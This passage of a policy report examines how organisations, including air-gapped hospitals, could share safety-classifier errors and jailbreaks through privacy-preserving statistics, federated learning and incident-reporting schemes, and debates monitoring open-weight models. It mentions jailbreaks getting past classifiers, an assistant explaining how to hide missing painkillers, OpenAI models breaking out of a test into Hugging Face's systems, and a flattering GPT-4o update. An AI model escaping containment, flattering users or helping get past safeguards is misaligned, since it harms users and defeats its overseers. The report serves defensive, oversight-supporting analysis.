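2. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small.
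3. A language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation.
4. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common ones.
5. A language model writes a summary from those keywords alone, without seeing the conversations.

Each noisy step uses part of the privacy budget, and the parts add up. Liu and colleagues' loosest setting used 10 for clustering, 5 for keyword counts, 1 for group sizes and 1 for building the keyword list, or 17 in total. Their strictest setting used 5 in total. From the loosest setting to the strictest, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of topics covered fell from 72% to 8%. A version without privacy noise covered 91%.

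A language model judge rated the surviving summaries above those from a simplified copy of Clio in 62% to 70% of comparisons. However, both kinds scored poorly when the judge rated each summary separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

*Urania*'s tests used public conversations, but Google has since applied the method to its own users' prompts. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes using it to analyse those for image generation and editing.

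Google's provably private insights system is further along. A user's device encrypts a record and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service releases the decryption key only to those programs, which run in trusted hardware. A language model assigns each record to a topic, and another program counts the topics and adds noise to the counts before any analyst sees them. The hardware replaces the trusted aggregator in the 50-site example, so users don't have to trust Google's staff with their data.

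Cheu and colleagues report that the system runs in production and classifies transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic. *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Tandon, 2026) presented the design at a privacy conference, and its slides list a privacy budget of ε = 1 per user for discovering topics. The 2025 design protected each upload rather than each person, so the guarantee for each user depended on how often their device sent data. It also did not prevent leaks through side channels, such as a program's running time.

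The table separates systems in use from those that researchers have only tested.

| System | What analysts or other sites receive | Status | Privacy budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's provably private insights | Noisy topic counts | In production | 1 for discovering topics |
| Anthropic Insights | Summaries and tallies | In use | No formal limit |
| Urania | Summaries from noisy keyword counts | Used in a Google study of real prompts | 5 to 17 in tests |
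| BinaryShield | Noisy fingerprints of attacks | Experiment | 2 per bit in the main test |
| Jayathilaka's detector | Classifier weights | Experiment | No formal limit |

In every system in use, one company analyses activity on its own products, and none of these systems combines attack data from separate organisations. The open-source guardrail prompt-shield is a rare attempt to do so, using a shared, digitally signed feed of attack signatures. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) presents the feed as the only known one of its kind for language model security.

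### Noise hides rare attacks best

Differential privacy hides whatever only one contributor has, including the first sighting of a new attack. If 1 of the 50 sites had been attacked instead of 5, the trusted aggregator's alarm would miss the attack 89% of the time.

Systems that discover categories have a similar problem. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, describe a Google method that keeps a newly discovered category only if its noisy count exceeds

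1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 5 and δ at one in a million, a category would need a noisy count of about 25. An attack that had appeared ten times would almost certainly stay hidden.

SHIP partly compensates by asking a language model to suggest categories that may be missing from the data. This and other changes made its answers to factual questions about a public set of chats on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the best rival's. These suggestions should help with known but uncommon kinds of misuse, but they are less likely to help with a new jailbreak, because a model can't suggest a technique it has never encountered.

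Regular reports need more noise to give the same privacy. If each site reports monthly with ε = 1, its ε for the year adds up to 12. To keep the year's total at 1, each report could use only ε = 1/12, which would raise the standard deviation of the aggregator's noise from 1.4 to 17. The sites would then have to trade off frequent warnings, strong privacy and the ability to detect an attack on five of them.

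Common errors are much easier to share. Suppose 200 clinicians at one hospital had a harmless question blocked last month. If the hospital counts each clinician once and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, the published figure will still be close to 200, but it won't be obvious from it whether any particular clinician was counted. Pooled statistics will therefore tend to improve false-positive rates sooner than recall, just as users' complaints do.

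### Nobody labels the misses

The 50-site example assumed that all five attacked sites knew about the attack. If each had only a one-in-five chance of recognising it, the expected number of true "yes" answers would be 1, and the alarm would usually not go off. If none of the sites recognised the attack, no privacy method could detect it from their answers.

Federated learning has the same gap. If each site retrains on its own classifier's verdicts, as Piet and colleagues did, averaging 50 classifiers will preserve any miss they share.

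Sites may not need many labels if those they have are correct. *DeTox-Fed* (2026) reports that a federated detector of toxic conversations on social media remained effective when servers had few labels of their own and, on one of the two networks tested, when some servers did not take part. But other users can see toxic posts and complain about them, while a successful jailbreak is usually visible only to the person who wrote it.

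Local audits could supply some of the missing labels. Only the corrected labels would enter federated training, and the conversations would stay inside.

### What a model update gives away

Weights look meaningless to a person, but they can contain a surprising amount of the data behind them. Take a simple classifier like Jayathilaka's, which multiplies each number in a prompt's embedding by a weight and adds a constant called the bias. One training step on one prompt changes them by

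change in weights = −η(p − y)x
change in bias = −η(p − y)

Here x is the embedding, p is the classifier's predicted probability of an attack, y is the correct label (1 for an attack, 0 for a harmless prompt), and η is the step size. Dividing the first change by the second gives x exactly, so anyone who received the update could compute the prompt's embedding. Gill and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from embeddings.

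Real updates combine many prompts and many steps, which makes the prompts harder to recover, but not impossible. Sites can use secure aggregation so that the coordinator sees only the combined update, and add noise to limit what the combined update reveals. Jayathilaka's paper recommends both for sensitive settings, but its experiment used neither. A hospital that joined such a project because "no data leaves the site" would be relying on a guarantee that sharing updates instead of prompts does not provide by itself.

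### Dishonest participants

A participant can also corrupt the shared classifier, deliberately or because an attacker has taken over its system. The weighted average makes this easy if the coordinator accepts each site's reported prompt count without checking it. Suppose 49 honest sites each train on 1,000 prompts, and a dishonest one claims 49,000. The dishonest site then controls half of the average, and it could teach the classifier to let a particular kind of attack through at every site.

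Limiting each site's weight reduces the damage, and the coordinator can also look for suspicious updates. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trains a small classifier on simulated honest and malicious updates, then uses it to examine real ones. *Safe-FCL* (2026) estimates how risky each participant is and accounts for that when combining updates. Both concern training language models rather than guardrails, and both learn from examples of malicious updates that researchers made. A new kind of sabotage might not resemble those examples, and an honest poisons unit might look suspicious because its data is unusual.

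These checks conflict with secure aggregation, which prevents the coordinator from examining individual updates. *SRFed* (2026) addresses both threats together and notes that earlier combinations of privacy and defence had drawbacks such as heavy computation. Trusted hardware is another option, because a program inside it could inspect each update and release only the average.

Counts are safer than classifiers in this respect. When a trusted aggregator limits each site to one bit, a dishonest site can change the total by only 1. If sites randomise their own answers, a site that always reports yes adds about 1.6 to the estimate. Several dishonest sites could still cause a false alarm, but staff can investigate that more easily than a hidden weakness in a classifier.

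Some participants may contribute nothing. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) lists free-riding as a risk when allied forces train a shared model. A bank has the same incentive to free-ride if it receives an improved classifier whether or not it labels its own data.

### What an air-gapped site can export

Federated learning works poorly across an air gap because it needs repeated exchanges. Jayathilaka's ten rounds would take ten months with monthly transfers, and someone would have to approve exporting weights that no reviewer can read. Google's system needs a network connection to upload records.

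A written summary needs only one transfer, and people can check every word. Each month or quarter, a site could group its prompts by topic on its own machines, count the classifier's known errors in each group and add noise to the counts. A reviewer would remove anything identifying before someone carried the file out. A hospital might report that its classifier wrongly blocked questions about drug doses from roughly 200 clinicians, and describe the usual form of those questions without quoting any. The vendor could write its own examples from that description.

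In Anthropic's pilot, staff read every group description before releasing it and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of them. The data came only from consumer accounts, so a hospital or defence agency would probably need to remove more. Anthropic also withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. Those are the details a vendor most needs to repair a classifier, so an isolated site would have to send them to the vendor privately.

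The site must decide whom the noise should protect. Noise that hides each clinician's contribution barely changes the hospital's total, but it does not hide that the hospital had the problem. If the hospital needs to keep that secret too, it has to send its figures through an aggregator it trusts, and the noise will hide any attack that only that hospital has seen.

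## Reporting incidents and new attacks by hand

Someone who finds a new attack at an air-gapped site, even a small clinic, can write a report and send it out with the next transfer. Finding a suitable recipient is harder. Most AI reporting schemes are designed for the companies that build models, and those that are laws generally apply only after serious harm.

### What a person can send

An incident report describes what went wrong, when, whom it affected and how the site responded. It helps a regulator judge how serious a problem is, but it may not contain what an engineer needs to fix the classifier.

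A flaw report describes a weakness, whether or not it has harmed anyone. The vendor has to be able to reproduce the error, so the report should include the exact prompt, the classifier's version, threshold and score, and the main model in use. Some classifiers give different results for the same prompt on different runs, so the report should also state how many attempts got through. If the vendor runs the same prompt through the same version and the classifier flags it, the fault is probably in the site's settings or the surrounding software.

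Often the site can't release the exact prompt. It can send a cleaned attack example instead, which staff could prepare as follows:

1. They rerun the original prompt to confirm that the classifier misses it.
2. They replace names, dates, record numbers and similar details with invented ones.
3. They run the new version and check that the classifier still misses it.
4. Someone with authority to release data reads it and approves the transfer.

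The third step is necessary because the classifier may have been reacting to one of the details that staff removed. For a jailbreak, staff can often keep the text that disguises the request and replace the request itself with one from a public test set, so that no patient information remains. Cleaning a prompt on a new topic could take several attempts, because the sensitive details may be what misled the classifier.

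Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a vendor may need only one cleaned example of an attack for retraining. Someone at the site has already done the hard part by recognising the attack.

### Who accepts reports

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, accepts reports of AI incidents from anyone. The table compares their schemes with a proposed US centre, two state laws and two sets of European rules.

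| Scheme | Who reports | What triggers a report | What it contains | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | The six member companies | Members decide | Jailbreaks and other flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | None | Other members |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone | An incident in an AI system in use | The affected system and users, the attacker, how staff detected it | None | Trusted contributors, in anonymised form |
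| US AI information-sharing centre (proposed) | Probably AI companies | Not settled | Threat information | Not settled | Probably government and critical industries |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may also report | A "critical safety incident" | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour disclosure, a suitable authority such as the police |
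| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" | A first report, then the results of an investigation | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive incidents | The national market surveillance authority |
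| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | A serious incident | The harm, the chain of events, causes, response, related near misses | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

### Voluntary sharing

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes what they may share and how recipients may use it. Permitted uses include improving defences against known attacks and generating synthetic training data to close known safety gaps. One member could therefore train its classifier on a jailbreak that another member found.

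The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them make their models safer. The update doesn't give figures for how many attacks they shared or how much any classifier improved, so it's hard to tell whether they share attacks regularly or only occasionally. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies rather than customers such as hospitals.

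MITRE's scheme is open to them now, since anyone can submit an incident through a public website. SecurityWeek reports that organisations that do so are considered for membership in the trusted group. Members receive anonymised data about other incidents. MITRE's *Threat informed defense to secure AI* (2024) explains that the records build on STIX, a standard format security teams already use to share threat information. A bank could therefore load the records into its existing software, and an air-gapped site could carry them in by hand.

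The AI information-sharing centre proposed in President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan would be a closer match for critical industries. It would spread warnings about AI security threats across sectors such as energy and finance. Similar centres already exist for individual sectors, but this would be the first for a technology. In February 2026 a federal official told reporters that a draft plan was moving through government, but that there was no timeline for opening the centre (Cybersecurity Dive).

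The administration then launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse announced in July that collects software vulnerabilities discovered by AI systems, so that companies don't all search for and report the same ones. The developers involved include makers of open-source models, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). But Gold Eagle handles weaknesses that AI finds in other software, and nothing in the announcement suggests that it is also meant to collect reports of classifier blind spots, which are weaknesses in the AI system itself.

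### Laws that wait for harm

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
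- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Only the fourth kind of incident can require a report before anyone is harmed, and it concerns a model's behaviour towards its developer rather than an attack by a user.

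These limits had consequences within months. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and OpenAI asked the state to strengthen it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). If the law's definition excludes a break-in at another company, it also excludes a much smaller event, such as a wording that gets past a hospital's classifier.

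Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, through the same confidential portal as developers. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but need not review the public's. From January 2027 it must publish an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures, which should give the first official count of the reports it has reviewed.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline should help officials respond to an emergency, but neither law requires developers to report smaller failures.

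The European Union's definition is broader. Under the AI Act, a serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents. It was due to apply from August 2026, but it depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which EU lawmakers have postponed to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

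Developers of general-purpose models already use the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help them comply with the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026. Developers that sign the code agree to include patterns of related near misses, meaning errors that could have caused harm but didn't, when they report a serious incident. Regulators can therefore learn about near misses under the code only after real harm has followed.

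A June 2026 draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets US technical standards, bring people together to consider a voluntary process for reporting AI security and safety incidents. Even if it passes, a hospital would have to wait for a working reporting scheme.

### One missed attack at a hospital

Suppose a pharmacist at an air-gapped hospital reads a sample of unflagged prompts and finds a wording the classifier misses. An employee had used it out of curiosity, and the assistant had explained how to hide missing painkillers in the stock records. Nobody acted on the answer, and no patient was harmed.

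No scheme in the table requires the hospital to report this event. The state laws impose duties on frontier developers, and the event isn't a critical safety incident anyway. The public can use California's portal, but only for critical safety incidents. In Europe, the event would fall outside both Article 73 and the code of practice because it caused no serious harm.

The pharmacist could submit a report to MITRE's scheme describing the assistant, how the wording works and how the audit caught it. Trusted contributors would receive an anonymised version, and the hospital might be invited to join them. This would warn other organisations, but it would not necessarily get the classifier fixed, because its vendor may not be a contributor.

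Hospitals cannot submit anything to the Forum directly. If the classifier came from Meta or Microsoft, the hospital could report the problem to that company, which could then tell the other five members. The agreement covers jailbreaks but focuses on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The members would probably be interested in a general technique for disguising requests, but not in a phrase that works only in one hospital's stock system.

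The hospital's best choice is therefore to write to the vendor directly and send a copy to MITRE. It could also warn Health-ISAC, the health sector's centre for sharing information about cyber threats, whose members are the most likely to face the same attack. All of this depends on the hospital deciding that the effort is worthwhile.

Even if the assistant's answer had led to one patient's death, California would still not require a report, because a user's misuse of a hospital assistant doesn't fit any of the law's four categories. Once the EU's postponed rules apply, a European provider would have to report such a death within 10 days if the assistant counted as high-risk.

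The same European rules offer a better way to report near misses. Hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems will have to monitor them and, where relevant, pass information to the provider, which must collect data on how its system performs in use. This comes closer than any other law discussed here to restoring the feedback loop. But a general office assistant may not count as high-risk, even in a hospital, and a company other than the provider may supply its separate safety classifier.

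An air gap also delays reporting deadlines. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer with no access to a site can't discover one there until someone reports it. At a hospital with monthly transfers, a report would wait about two weeks on average before the 15 days began.

### Disclosing flaws before anyone is harmed

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws rather than incidents. The system comes from software security, where researchers have long reported weaknesses privately so that companies can fix them before attackers learn about them.

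Under their plan, people who find flaws would use a standard form that records the system, its version, how to reproduce the problem and whom it could affect. AI companies would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws, and would promise not to sue or ban people who test systems in good faith. A central body would then pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

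The third part would help most with classifiers. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and someone at a hospital can't be expected to know which ones or find a contact at each. A central body could test the hospital's example on many classifiers and alert the vendors whose products miss it.

Part of this already exists for software. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has helped people who find flaws coordinate with companies since 1988, and Gold Eagle sends some of its reports through the centre's online platform. In April 2025 the centre published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. The notice shows that an established security body can handle such a flaw, but a routine service for classifiers would require much more than one notice.

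The proposal would help a hospital only if the hospital's staff counted as finders. Much of it concerns outside researchers who risk breaking a company's terms by testing its public service. A pharmacist who audits the hospital's own system faces less risk of breaking the vendor's terms but more risk from the employer, who may not want outsiders to know about a flaw. A vendor could address this with a short contract clause that permits customers to report flaws and gives them a private address for doing so.

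ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit launched in 2025, takes a more public approach through its model community, where people who use open safety models can exchange policies, test results and advice. The community began alongside OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, and OpenAI also released its policies for teenagers through it.

A public forum suits the errors that incident schemes leave out. Suppose a hospital finds that rewording one line of its policy stops the classifier from blocking pharmacists' questions about lethal doses. It could post the old line, the new line and the change in error rates without revealing any prompts, and another hospital could bring the improved policy into its offline system with its next transfer. But a public forum is the wrong place for a working jailbreak, because attackers can read it too.

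### Why organisations stay silent

US officials have discussed fear of legal trouble more than any other obstacle. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects organisations that share information about cyber threats, including from some lawsuits and antitrust claims. But this protection has become unreliable. The law lapsed in September 2025, Congress revived it through a series of short extensions with further gaps, and it will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts. Banks and utilities want it extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

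Renewing the law would not settle whether it protects the hospital. The law covers "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of an attack on a computer system. Wording that gets past a safety classifier might qualify as a way of defeating a security control, but a hospital's lawyer could reasonably doubt it. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warns that the protections depend on conditions even for ordinary software vulnerabilities, and that they may not cover reports sent through a university-run platform.

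Other protections have also weakened. The Department of Homeland Security has replaced a council where companies could discuss threats with government, and the new one lacks liability protection. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, objected that companies had relied on that protection to speak frankly, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. In November a White House task force discussed how to let banks, energy companies and emergency services report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that the task force adopted no new protection.

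Legal protection is worth having, but it deals with only some of a hospital's worries. If a hospital reports in March that its classifier misses a dangerous wording, and the same wording harms a patient in June, the report is evidence that the hospital knew. A lawyer can therefore see silence as safer for the hospital, even though it doesn't make patients safer. A law that barred plaintiffs from using such reports would encourage hospitals to write them, but would put patients who later sue at some disadvantage.

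Press coverage of an incident can embarrass a hospital even if it faces no legal penalty. Anonymous reporting helps prevent this. MITRE removes identifying details before it distributes a record, and the CERT Coordination Center's platform accepts some anonymous reports. But a vendor can't ask an anonymous reporter which version was running or whether a proposed fix works. An intermediary that knows the hospital's identity but keeps it from the vendor could pass questions and answers between them. Even then, a report that mentions an air-gapped children's hospital with a particular prescribing system may identify it.

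Neither remedy helps with classified information, because a promise not to sue doesn't authorise a cleared analyst to release a prompt, and removing the analyst's name doesn't declassify it. California's law doesn't apply where it would strictly conflict with a federal contract, so it can't require such reports either. A defence agency could at most appoint someone to review sanitised examples and release those that reveal nothing about its work.

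The last obstacle is that a good report of an attack contains enough detail to repeat it. Anyone who sees the hospital's example can try it on other hospitals before their classifiers improve. The Forum limits this danger by restricting who receives information and what they may do with it, but sharing with so few recipients leaves most potential victims without a warning.

Software security researchers handle this by telling the vendor first and the public later, so that users have time to install a fix. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes 45 days after the first report, which is too soon for many isolated sites. If a vendor released a corrected classifier on day 10, a site with quarterly transfers and five days of testing would start using it around day 60 on average, about two weeks after the attack became public. Vendors should warn offline customers privately that an urgent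 update is coming, so that they can arrange a special transfer.

### Harm is too rare to learn from

Harm triggers nearly all the mandatory reports in the table. A vendor can't maintain a classifier using those reports alone, because most of the classifier's errors harm no one.

Suppose that a new attack succeeds three times a month at each of 50 hospitals, and that one in every 1,000 successful attacks injures a patient. With 150 successes a month, the first injury would come after nearly seven months on average. The chance of a full year with 1,800 successful attacks and no injury would be about one in six. A regulator who saw no reports in that year might conclude that the classifiers were working.

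If staff recognised one in five of the successful attacks and reported half of those, the vendor would receive about 15 reports a month. The first would arrive within a few days, plus the wait for a transfer, and in two months the vendor would have the 30 examples that Sangfor's process requires.

Harm reports also give a distorted picture of which errors matter. Whether a miss injures someone depends largely on what happens next. If the classifier lets through the same absurd dose at two hospitals, a nurse may catch it at one but not the other, and only the second hospital would file an incident report. Wrongly blocked questions would hardly ever appear in harm reports, even if they delayed hundreds of pharmacists a day. A vendor that relied only on these reports would hear about a few dramatic misses and have little reason to reduce false alarms.

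The Forum accepts that near misses matter but opposes making companies report them all. It argues that broad duties would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and that companies will say less in voluntary discussions if what they say can trigger a legal obligation. Its members have an interest in keeping any duty narrow because they would have to comply with it, but the argument is still reasonable. If every hospital had to send a formal report each time its classifier made a mistake, most would probably look less hard for mistakes.

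But the Forum's alternative is voluntary sharing, and its own scheme is closed to the people who see near misses at isolated sites. Aviation collects near misses through a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976 for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The system has received more than two million reports. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. NASA has no power to punish anyone, so it is easier to trust than the regulator.

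A version for hospitals could accept cleaned examples of both misses and wrongly blocked questions, test them on several classifiers and send each vendor the ones its product gets wrong. It would need people who understand both medicine and classifiers, and a clear promise about what it would tell regulators. Its sample would be biased, since hospitals with the staff to run audits would send most of the reports. Vendors couldn't calculate a miss rate from these reports without knowing how many prompts the hospitals had checked. Asking each hospital to report that number, even in months when it found nothing, would fix much of this problem and add only one line to the form.

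## Open-weight models and the dispute over monitoring

A hospital with an air-gapped system can usually still contact its supplier. But a company that downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, may have no contact with the developer. The developer doesn't know who is running the model, so it can't ask users about errors or warn them about new attacks.

### What a developer gives up

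*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why a developer can't regain control of a model after releasing its weights. Filters that screen prompts and answers are separate from the model, so anyone running it can leave them out. People can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer can't withdraw copies already in use, even if it finds a serious fault.

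In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and that the model encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

A developer can still monitor an open-weight model that runs on its own servers. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Someone who downloads the weights gets the training but doesn't have to run any screening or monitoring.

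Even on classified networks, Anthropic keeps more control than the developer of an open-weight model does. It still knows the customer, hears about some faults and can supply a replacement.

### Open-weight classifiers

Llama Guard is also an open-weight model, but people download it to block harmful content, so they have no reason to disable it and may welcome a better version. Someone who downloads a general-purpose model to commit fraud doesn't want a filter or an update.

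Meta still can't count on learning from Llama Guard's mistakes, because users don't have to send feedback. It also can't replace old copies, so a site may keep using an outdated version until someone there looks for a newer one.

Outside testing makes up for some of the missing feedback. Yang and colleagues could measure how often Llama Guard missed disguised requests because they could run it themselves, and Meta can read their results. Attackers can also run it and try different wordings in private until one gets through.

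### Misuse that nobody sees

Critics of open release worry most about models that can attack computer systems. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report Anthropic's tests of Z.ai's model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The model can build working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

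Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, had found related weaknesses in Z.ai's previous model. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. It refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building exploits without an openly malicious purpose. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on the risk, since anyone who hosts the model can remove its refusals.

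Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Defenders therefore have less time to fix software before attackers can use similarly skilled models that no vendor is monitoring.

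*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes less alarming results from a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, another leading open model. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20.

Evidence of actual harm is harder to find. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) relays the researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the model's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about ordinary misuse, because a company that suffers a break-in can't easily tell which model the attacker used. Anthropic can describe attacks that involved Claude because it has its own records, but Z.ai has no such records for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3.

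The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concluded that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace, according to a summary by the policy institute IISD.

### The case for private use

Defenders of open models point out that most private use is legitimate. A law firm can run an open model without sending client data to the provider, and the provider can't change or withdraw the model once the firm depends on it. AISI lists both among the benefits of open weights. Nobody expects the maker of a word processor to read what lawyers write with it, but the comparison is limited because a model, unlike a word processor, can build an exploit.

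Open weights also let outsiders look for flaws. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Some closed vendors give special access to people who study cyber defence, but Hanna Foerster, a researcher at Cambridge, says academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Hall quotes her in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, along with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who objects to a few companies controlling the most powerful systems.

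That concern about power is central for many defenders of open models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing the concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases and heavy-handed guardrails could strengthen a few companies and US agencies while doing little to fix vulnerable software. If everyone had to use monitored models, a few vendors could see what much of the world asks and deny access to anyone they chose.

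Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Lawfare cites a source close to the Trump administration who told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

The camps overlap more than the lobbying suggests. Seger also co-authored Casper's paper on the risks. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that Anthropic has said it supports "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert criticised "fearmongering" but conceded that an open model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares.

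The dispute is mainly about when a model becomes too dangerous to release. It matters little that a vendor can't see how people use a model that can do little harm. The public has much more reason to want monitoring when one user could do enormous damage, although monitoring the best closed models helps less once attackers can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good.

In 2024 the US government decided that models had not reached that point. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, considered restricting open weights, continuously evaluating their risks, or promoting openness. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) announced that the agency had chosen monitoring without mandatory restrictions, and NTIA left open further action.

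NTIA recommended monitoring what models can do, rather than what people ask them. CAISI's tests, for example, can show that a model would help an attacker, but not how many attackers it has helped. NTIA also admitted that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases, so its recommendation is weak guidance for the models of 2026.

### Monitoring by hosts and hubs

Many people pay a hosting company to run open-weight models for them instead of downloading the models. The host receives their prompts, so it could do nearly everything the vendor of a closed model does, including screening requests, keeping logs and suspending accounts. If it hosts several models, it could also notice an attack that works on all of them.

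But customers can choose their host. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, recommends services that let customers bring their own model and don't add refusals, such as Baseten, Together AI, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry. A host could still monitor use without refusing anything, but a bank that objected to Anthropic storing its prompts would probably object to a host storing them too. An attacker with enough hardware can run the model without a host.

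Buyers can't judge a host's protections from published tests of the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that the same tests, especially those of safeguards, might give different results through Z.ai's service or another host's. The developer also won't learn from a host's records unless the two companies agree to share them.

Model hubs such as Hugging Face, where developers publish weights, have even less information about how models are used. A hub records which files people upload and download but receives no prompts from the copies they run elsewhere. Download counts are a poor measure of usage because one download can serve a whole company, while automated software may fetch the same file hundreds of times.

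Model-hosting hubs can remove models that people have altered for abuse. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that hubs struggle to identify the ones that break their rules. Testing every upload would be expensive, particularly if the test involved retraining the model to see what it could be made to do.

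Researchers can sometimes work out which model another descends from by comparing their weights. Developers can also add watermarks, hidden features that identify a model. Users can switch off watermarks that depend on how the software picks each word, so more durable watermarks have to be built into the weights. These methods help investigators trace a copy they have obtained, but they don't reveal private copies or the prompts people give them.

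### Reports from companies downstream

A company that builds a product on an open model can report the model's errors to the developer, but like other users, it will mostly report harmless requests that the model refused.

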